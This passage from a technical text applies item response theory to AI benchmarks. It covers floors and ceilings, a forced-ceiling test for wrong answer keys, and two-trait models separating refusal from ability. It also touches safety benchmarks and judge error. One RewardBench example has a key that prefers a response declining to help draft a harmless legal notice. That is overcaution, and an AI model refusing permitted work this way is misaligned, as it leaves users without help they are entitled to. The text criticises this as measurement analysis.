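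Jian and colleagues tested this by simulating students on a 45-item test. When nobody guessed, the 2PL recovered the true abilities almost exactly. Adding floors of about 0.2 lowered the estimates by 0.49 to 0.63, depending on the student's ability. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because it kept the difficulties and discriminations at their 2PL values when it added the floors. A full fit would adjust those parameters too, which would reduce the error. Even so, a parameter that corrects for some test-takers' behaviour can distort the scores of those who behave differently.

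Their alternative applies the floor only where a student's predicted chance of success is low enough that guessing is likely. An evaluator cannot use this rule for refusals, because a low predicted chance of success does not indicate that a system will refuse. "Modelling refusal and ability as two separate traits" covers models that give each system its own refusal parameter.

### What ceilings changed in tests of people

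The pulls suggest why students' ability estimates hardly moved when Barton and Lord added ceilings of 0.99 and 0.98. A ceiling of 0.98 matters mainly when a strong student fails a very easy item, and if students slip on only 2% of such items, few will have more than one or two of these failures on a test. The effect was also small in Jian and colleagues' simulations when students slipped 3% of the time and nobody guessed. The 2PL underestimated an ability of 2 by only 0.13 and an ability of −2 by 0.06.

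Interest in the ceiling revived partly because of adaptive tests, where an early careless error leads to easier questions and may leave the student too few questions to recover. As Jian and colleagues recount, Rulison and Loken found in 2009 that a ceiling reduced the estimation error for strong students who had missed the first two items. Bert Green disagreed in 2011, arguing that very proficient people rarely miss items of middling difficulty and that the supposed bias came from selective analysis of the data. Most AI benchmarks give every system the same items, so an early failure does not change the later questions. Green's objection is also weaker for AI systems, because a strong system may refuse an item of any difficulty.

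Loken and Rulison (2010), in *Estimation of a four-parameter item response theory model*, simulated data with both floors and ceilings and fitted models with two, three and four parameters. They used a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior assumptions about likely parameter values. The four-parameter model fitted best, as expected. The ability estimates from the different models correlated almost perfectly, so the extra parameters barely changed the ranking. But at the high and low ends of the scale, confidence intervals from models with too few parameters contained the true value less often than they should.

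In AI evaluation, the top end of the scale is often of most interest, and a leaderboard could rank systems there in nearly the right order but with misleading error bars. A near-perfect correlation across all test-takers also doesn't guarantee that every estimate is sound. If one system in a hundred refuses heavily and the rest do not, its estimate can be badly wrong while the correlation stays high.

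According to Zhang and colleagues, Loken and Rulison needed strong priors on the floor and ceiling to recover the parameters well, and Culpepper warned that such priors can cause serious errors if they are centred on the wrong values. Culpepper's simulations in *Revisiting the 4-Parameter Item Response Model* (2015) supported uniform priors, which treat all values in a range as equally likely. He then fitted a four-parameter model to 7,491 adolescents' answers to a bullying questionnaire and concluded that it was useful for large surveys. AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers, so the choice of prior matters more. The section "Fitting the model with few systems and testing the extra parameters" covers this problem and whether ceilings improve the fit on AI data.

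Failures by able people can be at least as common as lucky guesses. *3PL IRT or Rasch?* examines 13 multiple-choice items from a survey of adult literacy in the United States. Two showed signs of guessing, and three showed signs of carelessness, meaning that able people unexpectedly failed them. *The No-U-Turn sampler and its mixture-modeling revision* cites several studies that found the ceiling particularly useful in large, low-stakes tests, where strong students may make mistakes because they are not motivated.

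Guessing and slip rates also depend on who takes the test. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) estimated both rates for the same physics questions in two groups of students, one from the US. The slip rate on item 10 was 12% in the US group and 88% in the other, and the guessing rate on item 4 was 17% and 48%, respectively. The model was probably wrong about what the students with the 88% slip rate knew or how they read the question, since carelessness can hardly explain a rate that high. Evaluators should likewise be cautious about reusing an item's floor and ceiling from one panel of AI systems on another, particularly if the new systems refuse more or less often.

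## Telling a refused item from a faulty one

The main causes of a low item ceiling call for different treatments:

| Cause | What the strongest systems usually do | What to do with the item |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread refusal | Decline | Keep it and report the refusals separately |
| Wrong answer key | Agree on one other answer | Correct the key and rescore |
| Ambiguous question | Choose between two defensible answers | Reword it or drop it |
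| Task too hard | Give various wrong answers, or share an attractive one | Keep it |

An evaluator has to read the responses to be sure whether an item was refused or is faulty, but benchmarks often have thousands of items. Statistical methods help to choose which items to check.

### The ceiling as a feasibility score

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) were early to use the ceiling for this purpose, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*. They analysed the answers of 161 systems to 11,873 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which systems copy their answers from a passage. They fitted a 4PL with the floor set to zero, called the ceiling *feasibility*, and took a value below 1 as a sign of errors that make an item unsolvable. Feasibility was above 0.93 for about 90% of the items and below 0.434 for 5%.

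One item with a feasibility of 0 asks for two types of Turing machines, which are theoretical models of a computer. The passage lists six types, but the answer key includes only one pair of them, and no system gave that exact answer.

Feasibility can also be high for a faulty item. Another question asks what reform followed the Nice Treaty of the European Union, and its key is a passage so long that only one of the 161 systems matched it exactly. The item's feasibility is still 0.995, because the fitted model has a high difficulty for the item instead of a low ceiling. When nearly every system fails an item, the two predict almost the same results, so the data can't distinguish them.

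Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 items by hand, but chose them by difficulty, discrimination and prediction error, so they did not test feasibility itself. Errors were common among the items with negative discrimination, on which weaker systems do better than stronger ones. *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper that also fits the 4PL, gives the average feasibility of each benchmark, which does not identify the items to inspect.

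### The forced-ceiling test

Land and Bikel developed a test of whether success on an item rises or falls with ability. Their 20,986 items came from seven benchmarks. Three contain multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science. In the other four, the system reads two or four responses to a prompt and picks the best. The 114 systems in their data date from 2023 to 2026.

They first removed 1,822 items, either because the most common answer was tied or invalid or because all the text-generating systems gave the same answer. The test then has three steps:

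1. Estimate the systems' abilities from the 16,300 items on which stronger systems clearly tended to do better. This fit sets every ceiling to 1 and every floor to the chance rate. The abilities then stay fixed, which limits the influence of faulty items on them.
2. Fit each of the 19,164 remaining items separately, once with its ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. The difficulty, discrimination and floor can take different values in the two fits.
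3. Subtract one log-likelihood from the other, where ℓ is the average per system:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

With a ceiling of 1, the item's curve can only rise or stay flat. With a ceiling of 0, the 4PL equation becomes

P(correct) = c·(1 − σ(a(θ − b)))

and the curve falls from c towards 0. The test therefore drops the usual rule that the ceiling must be above the floor. If Δℓ is positive, the falling curve fits better, which means that abler systems are less likely to agree with the key.

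A positive Δℓ flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (more than one answer was defensible), compared with only 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 items with the highest Δℓ, 95% had wrong keys, not counting subjective items.

The test still misses many faulty items. If the 3% applies to all 18,290 unflagged items in the fit, about 550 of them are mislabelled or subjective, compared with about 700 of the flagged ones.

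Ranking items by their fitted ceilings gave a precision of 87% in the top 200. It did worse partly because most ceilings were almost exactly 1 and another 151 were below 0.001, so the ceiling hardly distinguishes items within either group. The fit can also end at a poor solution. One mislabelled item received a ceiling of 0.73, which ranked it low on the list of suspects, although a falling curve fitted its responses better. Land and Bikel found that curve by restarting the fit from a falling one. Forcing the ceiling to each extreme avoids this problem.

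Counting how many of the ten strongest systems disagree with the key did nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. The count is a reasonable substitute when an evaluator has few systems. When Land and Bikel reduced the panel, the precision of Δℓ in the top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 systems to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven, while the count reached 75% with seven.

### How far to trust the precision figures

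These figures depend on labels that came largely from an AI system. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the key was right, giving it the arguments of up to three strong systems that agreed with the key and up to three that chose the leading alternative. The test flags items where strong systems disagree with the key, so a mistake that strong systems share could make both the flag and the label wrong. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 systems in the panel, but removing it barely changed the ranking.

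Land and Bikel also read every item with a Δℓ above 0.05, except those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They lacked the expertise to judge that set and assumed that all its keys were right. In the items they read, GPT-5.4 had found many real errors but sometimes judged a key correct when "subjective" would have been the better label.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead used human experts to review questions that statistical methods had flagged in nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the flagged questions proved to be flawed. The benchmarks and methods differ, so this doesn't show that the 95% is too high, but it suggests that flagged items are worth having an expert review.

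Six of the 165 GPQA questions had a positive Δℓ. Land and Bikel think that weaker systems guessed on these questions while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option, which would make success fall with ability even though the answer key is right. They conclude that response data can't distinguish this case from a wrong key, and that a high Δℓ is a reason to review an item, not to relabel it.

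### Refusals can produce the same flag

The test could also flag a refused item as having a wrong key, because success can fall as ability rises if stronger systems refuse the item more often and the evaluator scores refusals as failures. This is an inference from how the test works, and Land and Bikel did not check it.

Suppose 100 systems are asked an easy question about a pathogen. Half have an ability of −1 and never refuse. The other half have an ability of 1, and 35 of those 50 refuse.

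| | Weaker 50 systems | Stronger 50 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 14 |
| Attempted and wrong | 20 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 35 |
| Pass rate if refusals count as failures | 60% | 28% |
| Pass rate among attempts | 60% | 93% |

With refusals scored as failures, Δℓ is +0.053, high enough to put the item among those that Land and Bikel read by hand. If the evaluator leaves the refused cells blank, Δℓ is −0.055 and the item is no longer flagged. In this example, the refusal labels described earlier would therefore be enough to tell whether the item was refused or faulty.

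The forced-ceiling test flags an item only if refusals lower the stronger systems' pass rate by more than their better answers raise it. Here, at least 18 of the 50 stronger systems would have to refuse before their pass rate fell below 60%. If both groups refused 70% of the time, the weaker systems would pass about 18% of the time and the stronger ones about 28%. Success would still rise with ability, so the test would not flag the item, although its fitted ceiling could be low. An evaluator looking for refused items should therefore check both the flag and the fitted ceiling.

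Refusals were probably rare in Land and Bikel's data, since most of their items are mathematics questions or comparisons of existing responses. On a biology or cybersecurity benchmark, a larger share of the flagged items could have correct answer keys.

A key can also be wrong because it rewards a refusal. In one RewardBench item, a user wants help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. The key marks the response that declines as better than the one that provides a template and recommends a lawyer. The tested system only picks the better response and doesn't refuse anything itself. A system with good judgement fails the item because it picks the template.

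### Which wrong answer the systems choose

Wrong answers can help to separate the remaining causes, but a response matrix of 0s and 1s discards them. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, kept this information for 189 systems and 31,554 multiple-choice items from 14 benchmarks. They started from the nominal response model, which the psychometrician Darrell Bock published in 1972. It gives every option its own curve:

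P(option k) = exp(aₖθ + hₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + hⱼ)

The slope aₖ sets how the option's appeal changes with ability, and hₖ sets its basic appeal. The sum in the denominator runs over all the options, so the probabilities add to 1. Fei and colleagues added parameters for each system's confidence, its preference for certain answer positions and how it guesses.

Their version was 84.0% accurate at predicting whether a system would get an unseen item right, compared with 82.3% for the 4PL. They also calculated that knowing which option a system chose provides, on average, about twice as much information about its ability as knowing only whether the answer was right.

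Fei and colleagues built the model to measure ability, but its curves could also help show whether a suspicious item has the wrong answer key. In one astronomy question, the answer is the Sun, and Saturn attracts systems with partial knowledge. The strongest systems should choose a wrong option like Saturn less often. If the key is wrong, the option that is actually correct should become more popular as ability rises. However, the six GPQA questions show that an attractive wrong option can also become more popular, even among the strongest systems in the panel.

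The model has no category for refusals. Fei and colleagues used the probability a system gives each valid option at the first token of its answer, without letting it reason first. An evaluator with full responses could add "refused" as a category and see how the probability of refusal changes with ability. But like a shared ceiling, this would not capture an individual system's tendency to refuse.

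### The order of checks

Refusals come first because the evaluator already has the labels, and because the later checks work only on real attempts.

1. **List the suspicious items.** These are items with a low fitted ceiling or a positive Δℓ, and any that every system failed. The last group is easy to miss. Land and Bikel's filter removed 27 such items before the fit, and when they read them, they judged 22 to be mislabelled and five subjective.
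2. **Count refusals, abstentions and unusable outputs.** Leave those cells blank and look at the attempts that remain. If the pass rate now rises with ability to a high level, the key is probably right and the missing answers explain the low ceiling. If only a handful of attempts remain, the item could be both refused and faulty, and the next checks are still necessary.
3. **Compare the strongest systems' wrong answers.** Agreement on one answer makes the key suspect but does not prove it wrong. In one item, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and each later hour is "twice the cost". The strongest systems read this as repeated doubling and answer $105, but the key's $75 is also defensible.
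4. **Ask a subject expert to answer without seeing the key.** The expert should also say whether another answer is defensible. A question asking how viruses most commonly kill cells had a sound key when it had four options. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark it came from, expanded it to ten, and one of the new options was equally defensible.
5. **Trace the item to its source.** Benchmarks often copy items from older ones, errors included. In one arithmetic problem, two people eat four apples a day each for 30 days. The key is 150, an error inherited from the original benchmark, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options.

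If systems attempted the item and these checks find no fault in its key or wording, the item is probably too hard for the systems tested. The evaluator should keep it and repeat the test when stronger systems are available, because if the key is correct, more of them should eventually give the keyed answer.

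## Modelling refusal and ability as two separate traits

For each system and item, right/wrong data can reveal only the chance of a correct answer, and that chance is a product:

P(correct) = P(attempt) × P(solve)

P(attempt) is the chance that the system does not refuse, and P(solve) is the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose a system answers an item correctly 60% of the time. It may attempt the item every time and succeed in 60% of its attempts, attempt it 75% of the time and succeed in 80% of its attempts, or attempt it 60% of the time and always succeed. Repeated runs would measure the 60% more precisely but would not show which pair of probabilities produced it, which statisticians call an identification problem.

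### What each kind of refusal needs

An evaluator can sometimes separate the two factors without refusal labels, depending on what the refusal rate varies with:

| The refusal rate depends on | What the model needs | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The item only | A ceiling for each item | Pass rates of very able systems on that item |
| The system only | A ceiling for each system | That system's pass rates on very easy items |
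| Both | Refusal labels | The labels themselves |

In the earlier example, a system with an ability of 3 refused 20 of 100 items and got the same score as a system with an ability of 0.92 that refused none. If the evaluator adds items that are three units easier, the second system passes 99.7% of them. The first still passes about 80%, because it would solve nearly all of them but refuses a fifth. A ceiling of 0.8 would describe the first system's results well. The method works only if there are enough very easy items and the system refuses them as often as the others.

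Refusals on a capability benchmark probably depend on both the item's topic and how strict the system is. An item response model with sufficiently restrictive assumptions might separate refusal from lack of ability using only right/wrong data, but the separation would depend on those assumptions being correct. If refusals are labelled, the evaluator can count them directly.

### The two-step tree

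*IRTrees* (De Boeck and Partchev, 2012) describes a model for test questions that people skip. The same model applies to AI evaluations if a refusal is treated as a skipped question. It represents each response as a path through a tree with two branching points. At the first, the system either refuses or attempts the question, and at the second, its attempt is either right or wrong.

The first step has a refusal trait ω for each system and a trigger level t for each item:

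P(refuse) = σ(ω + t)

The second step is an ordinary item response model that applies only to attempts:

P(solve) = σ(a(θ − b))

A guessing floor can be added to the second step. The three outcomes then have these probabilities:

- Refusal: σ(ω + t)
- Attempted and wrong: (1 − σ(ω + t)) × (1 − P(solve))
- Correct: (1 − σ(ω + t)) × P(solve)

A system with ω = −3 refuses an ordinary item with t = 0 about 5% of the time and a pathogen question with t = 4 about 73% of the time. A more permissive system with ω = −5 refuses the same two items 0.7% and 27% of the time. The refusal scale needs an anchor, just as the ability scale does. Items that no system refuses have no finite trigger level, and the evaluator can leave them out of the first step.

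To write the likelihood, let R be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an attempt, and let y be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one:

L = ∏ σ(ω + t)^R · (1 − σ(ω + t))^(1 − R) × ∏ P(solve)^y · (1 − P(solve))^(1 − y)

The first product runs over all cells of the response matrix and contains only ω and t. The second runs only over attempts and contains only θ, a and b. An evaluator who treats each system's two traits as separate unknowns can therefore fit the two products separately, the first to the matrix of refusals and the second to the matrix of right and wrong answers, with refused cells left blank. The ability estimates are then exactly the same as those from an item response model that drops refusals, so the tree only adds a measure of each system's refusal tendency.

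The parts become linked when the evaluator assumes that the systems come from a population in which the two traits have a correlation ρ. The likelihood of one system's row is then an average over all possible pairs of traits:

L(row) = ∫∫ L₁(ω) · L₂(θ) · f(θ, ω; ρ) dθ dω

L₁ and L₂ are that system's share of the two products, and f is usually a bivariate normal distribution. If ρ is zero, f splits into two factors and separate fits are again enough. Otherwise a refusal carries some information about ability. For example, if stricter systems tend to be weaker, a high refusal rate lowers the ability estimate.

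De Boeck and Partchev fit their trees with glmer, a general-purpose function in the statistical language R. They turn each response into two rows of data, one for each branch, and leave the second blank after a skip. The function can estimate the correlation between the traits but not discriminations or guessing floors, so an evaluator who needs those has to use other software.

### System B under two assumptions

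System B got 105 items right and 35 wrong and refused 60, while System A attempted all 200 and got 120 right. Suppose that half of the items are easy (b = −1) and half are hard (b = 1), with a = 1 throughout, and that the evaluator knows these values from other systems. B's estimated ability then depends on which items it refused:

| | Easy items attempted | Hard items attempted | Estimated ability | Expected score on all 200 |
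|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, refusals unrelated to difficulty | 70 | 70 | 1.35 | 75% |
| B, refusals all on hard items | 100 | 40 | 0.85 | 66% |
| A | 100 | 100 | 0.51 | 60% |

If B refused only hard items, adjusting for difficulty cuts its lead over A to 0.34, about 1.3 times the lead's standard error, compared with 3.2 times if B's refusals were spread evenly. Counting the refusals as failures would give B an ability of 0.13.

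These figures ignore any correlation between the traits. Suppose that abilities in the population have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that the correlation is −0.6, and that B's refusal trait is 1.5 standard deviations above average. With evenly spread refusals, B's ability estimate is 1.29 if the evaluator assumes no correlation and 1.21 if they include it. The difference is small because B's 140 attempts provide much more evidence about its ability than its refusals do. The correlation matters most when a system attempts few items. On a benchmark a tenth as long, with the same proportions, the estimates would be 0.95 and 0.49.

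Neither version is right if, among items of equal difficulty, B tends to refuse those it would fail. The evaluator can calculate how strong this tendency would have to be to change the ranking. As found earlier, B would tie with A if it would pass only 15 of its 60 refused items. It would then have refused 45 of the 80 items it would fail (56%) and 15 of the 120 it would pass (12.5%), so its odds of refusing would be nine times as high on the items it would fail.

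### Skipped items in tests of people

This approach comes from research on people who leave questions unanswered. *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models* (Holman and Glas, 2005) proposed a procedure for judging whether missing answers can safely be ignored and for modelling them if not. It fitted a second item response model, alongside the ability model, to the record of which answers were missing, and tried the procedure on data from a medical disability scale. *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration* (Glas and Pimentel, 2006) found, using simulated data for adaptive tests, that treating missing answers as ignorable significantly increased estimation errors and that adding a second model for the missing answers largely solved the problem.

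Most such simulations created the missing answers with the same kind of model they then fitted. Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, tested what happens when omission depends on the answer itself. They simulated 3,000 people taking 32 items, with about 30% of the answers missing, and compared three treatments. The table gives the error in estimated average ability, where one unit is about one standard deviation of ability.

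| Which answers are missing | Scored as wrong | Left blank | Two-trait model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 30% | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 45% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones | −0.38 | +0.45 | +0.44 |
| 60% of wrong answers and no right ones | 0.00 | +0.96 | +0.93 |
| Those that a separate omission trait predicts | −0.93 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

The two-trait model removed the error only when omissions followed the model or were random. When people omitted answers because they would have been wrong, it did hardly better than leaving the cells blank. Leaving cells blank also worked well in the last row, although the omission trait there had a correlation of about −0.9 with ability. However, Debeer, Janssen and De Boeck (2017) conclude from their own simulations in *Modeling Skipped and Not-Reached Items Using IRTrees* that ignoring missing responses is less robust than people often assume.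 Pohl and Becker accept leaving cells blank if the correlation between omission and ability is below 0.3.

It may not be possible to tell from the data which row of the table applies. Pohl and Becker chose the settings for the last row so that the two-trait model would give nearly the same estimates as in the row above it, and the fit statistics were almost identical too. Yet scoring omissions as wrong is exactly right in one of these cases and off by almost a full standard deviation in the other.

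A strong correlation between the traits is a sign that the missing answers may not be ignorable, but the correlation can be weak even when they are not ignorable. When only 10% of answers were missing and people omitted answers they would have got wrong three times as often as ones they would have got right, the estimated correlation was −0.09.

Pohl and Becker also reanalysed the mathematics answers of 2,616 Italian students in PISA 2012, an international school survey. The students had omitted 11.7% of their answers, and the correlation between ability and the tendency to omit was about −0.6. Average ability was −0.05 when omissions were scored as wrong, 0.17 when they were left blank, and 0.15 under the two-trait model. Most of the change came from no longer scoring omissions as wrong, and adding the second trait moved the average by only 0.02.

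The main uncertainty for an AI evaluator is which row of the table refusals resemble. Abstentions probably resemble the second or third, since a system that abstains for lack of knowledge would often have been wrong. Policy refusals may be closer to the last row, because the topic triggers them. They could also be more likely with greater knowledge. A system that recognises the name of an obscure pathogen may refuse a question it could have answered, while a less knowledgeable system tries and fails.

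Omitted items also differ from items that a test-taker never reaches. *Modeling Omitted and Not-Reached Items in IRT Models* (Rose, von Davier and Nagengast, 2016) shows that the two kinds of missing answer have different statistical properties and builds a joint model that treats them differently. An AI agent that runs out of time or tokens before the last tasks in a fixed sequence resembles a student who does not finish a test, so an evaluator should not use those missing tasks to estimate the agent's refusal trait.

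### The Refusal Index

A brief search found no study that fits a two-trait item response model to refusals on a capability benchmark, though one may exist. The closest work on AI systems is about abstention. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a system's refusals match the questions it would get wrong. It tests 16 systems, mainly on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

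The method asks the questions in two passes. The first allows the system to return "UNANSWERED". The second repeats only the questions the system declined, with a prompt that requires an answer. Each question then has one label for whether the system declined it in the first pass and another for whether its eventual answer was wrong.

The Refusal Index is the rank correlation across questions between the chance of declining and the chance of error. It is 1 if the system is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if there is no relation. One pass gives only a yes or no for each label, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation with a Gaussian copula:

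1. Give every question two hidden scores, one for declining and one for error, with normal distributions and a correlation of ρ.
2. Set a cutoff on each score so that the shares above the cutoffs match the observed refusal and error rates.
3. Find the ρ at which the predicted share of questions above both cutoffs matches the share that the system both declined and got wrong.
4. Convert ρ to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

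If B correctly answered 15 of its 60 refused items on a second pass, ρ would be about 0.69 and the index 0.67. If it correctly answered 45, the same 75% success rate as on the other items, the index would be 0.

The Refusal Index is a correlation across questions within one system, while the tree's ρ is a correlation across systems. A system may decline exactly the questions it would fail even if strictness and ability are unrelated across systems.

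Pan and colleagues tested five systems with four first-pass prompts that encouraged declining to different degrees, and measured how much the scores varied. On average, the index had a standard deviation of 9% of its mean, compared with 39% for the refusal rate and 19% for accuracy on attempted questions. The index varied more for Gemma-3-12B, at 23%. The index also agreed well with a more compute-intensive measure that samples each question 100 times.

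Other results are weaker. Across eight test settings, the index ranked systems less consistently than plain accuracy did (0.47 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), although it did better once Pan and colleagues removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate. They also report that the Gaussian copula fitted better on average than three alternatives. But once the refusal and error rates are fixed, only one number in the counts can still vary, and the copula's single parameter can always match it, so a good fit is little evidence that the copula is right.

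The two-pass design can also be used for policy refusals because it supplies the missing answers on refused items. Pan and colleagues caution that the index may not carry over. A high index is good for abstention, but a policy refusal should depend on the risk of the request and not on whether the system knows the answer, so an index near 0 would not be a defect.

Pan and colleagues also count any non-answer in the second pass as wrong, which can distort the index when a system keeps refusing. The effect is small on factual questions because most systems comply with the instruction. But suppose B still refused 20 of its 60 items and got 30 of the other 40 right. That is again 75%, so its refusals would seem unrelated to its knowledge, but counting the 20 as wrong would give an index of 0.38. On a benchmark with policy refusals, the evaluator should report items that the system refuses twice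 as a separate group.

### A curve for propensities

The tree assumes that more of the refusal trait always means more refusals. But many tendencies can cause failure by being either too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls such a tendency a propensity and models the chance of success as a curve that rises and then falls as the propensity increases. In one of its examples, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. A very cautious system fails by taking the $10, and a reckless one fails by gambling on the $500.

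Each item has a lower limit bₗ and an upper limit bᵤ, and the curve is a product of two logistic functions:

P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − bₗ)) · σ(a′(bᵤ − θ))

Here θ is the system's propensity. If r is half the width of the band, the slope is a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and the scaling factor is A = 1/σ(a′r)². These make the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band and about one half at its edges. For the gamble, with limits of −3 and 1 and a = 1, the probability is 1 at θ = −1, 0.54 at either limit and 0.17 at θ = 2. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the curve becomes the ordinary 2PL.

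Refusing never earns a point on a capability benchmark, so only the upper limit applies to the refusal trait. With a slope of 1, the curve reduces to 1 − σ(ω − bᵤ), which equals the tree model's probability of an attempt when t = −bᵤ. The full curve would suit a test that mixes harmless and harmful requests, where a system can be too strict or too lax.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have GPT-4.1 assign the limits to each item using a written scale, instead of estimating them from a response matrix, so the method works even with a single system. None of the four propensities they studied is policy refusal. The closest is *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge.

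They then tested whether propensities help predict success. For each system, they used a classifier to predict which items the system would pass, based on ratings of how much each item demands of 18 capabilities, with or without ratings for propensities. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passed item gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed one. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the given text, adding propensities typically raised AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03.

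On six existing benchmarks with 12 systems, the average gain was indistinguishable from zero (0.0015) when the classifier had trained on items from the same benchmarks. On benchmarks the classifier had not seen, the average gain was 0.019, and 10 of the 12 systems improved. This modest gain comes from describing the items better, since the classifiers used the items' propensity demands but no second estimated trait for each system. It therefore supports recording what triggers a behaviour more directly than it supports the two-trait model.

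### What counts as the true answer on a refused item

To check any of these models, an evaluator needs to know how the system would have done on the items it refused. One way to find out is a second run that requires an answer, as in the Refusal Index. The wording of the prompt affects refusals on some tasks. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared prompts with and without an instruction that forced an answer. When systems had to judge how offensive a text was, they tended to refuse more without the instruction, and Llama2-13B refused 74% of the time. The wording made little difference on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

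A forced run may recover only some of the refusals, because an instruction to answer may have no effect on an input filter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public refusal benchmarks to several systems. Claude Opus 5 wrote refusals to 790 of them, and an input filter stopped another 794 before the system could respond. Two other systems in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, had no input blocks. Many of these prompts were written to provoke refusals, so the counts do not show how often filters block ordinary benchmark items.

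The instruction may also change ability. Pan and colleagues' second prompt includes ten worked examples, which could help a system with the answer format. The instruction also turns abstentions into guesses, so the analysis of a forced run on multiple-choice items needs a guessing floor. A system could also give a vague or careless answer to a question it still treats as unsafe.

An evaluator can detect some of these effects by running the forced prompt on every item, including those the system attempted the first time. If B's success rate on its 140 attempted items stays near 75%, the prompt has probably not changed its general ability much. Kazei's steering experiment included this kind of check. But the forced prompt could affect the refused items differently, and the evaluator cannot rule that out using the attempted items.

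The other candidate is a version of the system that the developer trained without refusals. It can answer the refused items without a special prompt, but outside evaluators rarely have access to one, and the different training may have changed its ability too. The closest evidence on this comes from *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which varied the refusal statements and explanations in the examples used for safety training and found negligible differences on six general benchmarks, including MMLU and the arithmetic test GSM8K. The study compared only different ways of teaching a system to refuse, so it does not show how a version with no refusal training would perform. General benchmarks also contain few questions of the kind that systems refuse, so ability on hazardous topics could change without affecting the scores.

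If an evaluator has access to both the released system and an unrestricted version, they should first compare the two versions' scores on the items that the released system attempts. If the scores agree, the unrestricted version's answers are a reasonable substitute for the ones the released system refused to give. If they differ, the gap on the refused items combines the effect of refusal with a difference in ability, and the evaluator can only report the unrestricted version's score as the score of a different system.

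## Safety benchmarks on which refusing is the correct answer

Some benchmarks test whether a system declines harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to build a weapon. A refusal scores 1 and a harmful answer scores 0. The equations stay the same, but θ now measures how strictly a system refuses. Nearly every system declines an easy item, while only the strictest systems decline a difficult one, perhaps because its wording hides the harm. The 1PL on such a benchmark is identical to the first step of the two-step tree, σ(ω + t), with θ in place of ω and −b in place of t.

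*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) calls θ a system's "latent safety ability" but describes it as a summary of safety-aligned behaviour, not correctness. A high θ is not always desirable, because a system that refused every request, harmful or not, would have the highest θ.

### Floors, ceilings and the judge

On most of these benchmarks an AI judge decides whether a response is safe. Suppose that the judge passes a share f of harmful answers and fails a share e of refusals. If σ is the probability that the system refuses, its chance of scoring 1 follows the earlier slip formula, with f as the floor and e as the slip rate:

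P(score of 1) = f + (1 − e − f)σ

Here the floor f is the share of harmful answers that a lenient judge marks as safe, not the chance of guessing correctly. Even a system that never refuses therefore scores above zero. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a plausible reason why a floor improved the fit on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

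The ceiling, 1 − e, falls when the judge is too severe or when strict systems occasionally comply. If strict systems comply at a rate s and the judge never marks a refusal as a failure, the ceiling is 1 − s(1 − f). For f = 0.10 and s = 0.05, the floor is 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.955.

Strict systems sometimes comply. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small systems 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The strictest system, Qwen3-8B, refused 92.5% of the time. Even so, 27.7% of the prompts received more than one label across its 20 runs, though some of that variation came from the judge.

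Inconsistent refusals alone do not justify adding a ceiling. The 2PL already allows for them when a system's strictness is close to the item's difficulty, and Larsen found the most instability on prompts with high compliance rates, especially requests for copyrighted text. A ceiling is needed only if strict systems sometimes comply with requests that far more permissive systems decline. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found no benchmark on which adding a ceiling improved the fit (see "Fitting the model with few systems and testing the extra parameters").

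### Weak systems that look safe

A system can also earn a 1 without refusing, because it is too weak to give useful help. Suppose a user asks for working malware and the system tries to write it, but the code does not run. A judge that looks for useful help will mark the response as safe. The chance of a safe score is then

P(safe) = 1 − P(attempt) × P(solve)

On these benchmarks, the earlier identification problem is reversed, because a high score can come from either refusal or lack of ability. A system that attempts every harmful request but produces usable help in only 10% of cases scores 90%, the same as a highly capable system that refuses nine requests in ten. The first system's score gives no information about what a more capable system with the same training would do.

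WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to bioweapons, is an extreme case. Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer on it as unsafe, so ignorance raises θ. The reversal also turns the guessing floor into a ceiling. If θ stands for knowledge of biology, the 3PL puts the chance of a wrong answer at

1 − P(correct) = (1 − c)·σ(a(b − θ))

On a four-option item with c = 0.25, this never exceeds 0.75, a limit that a 2PL leaves out.

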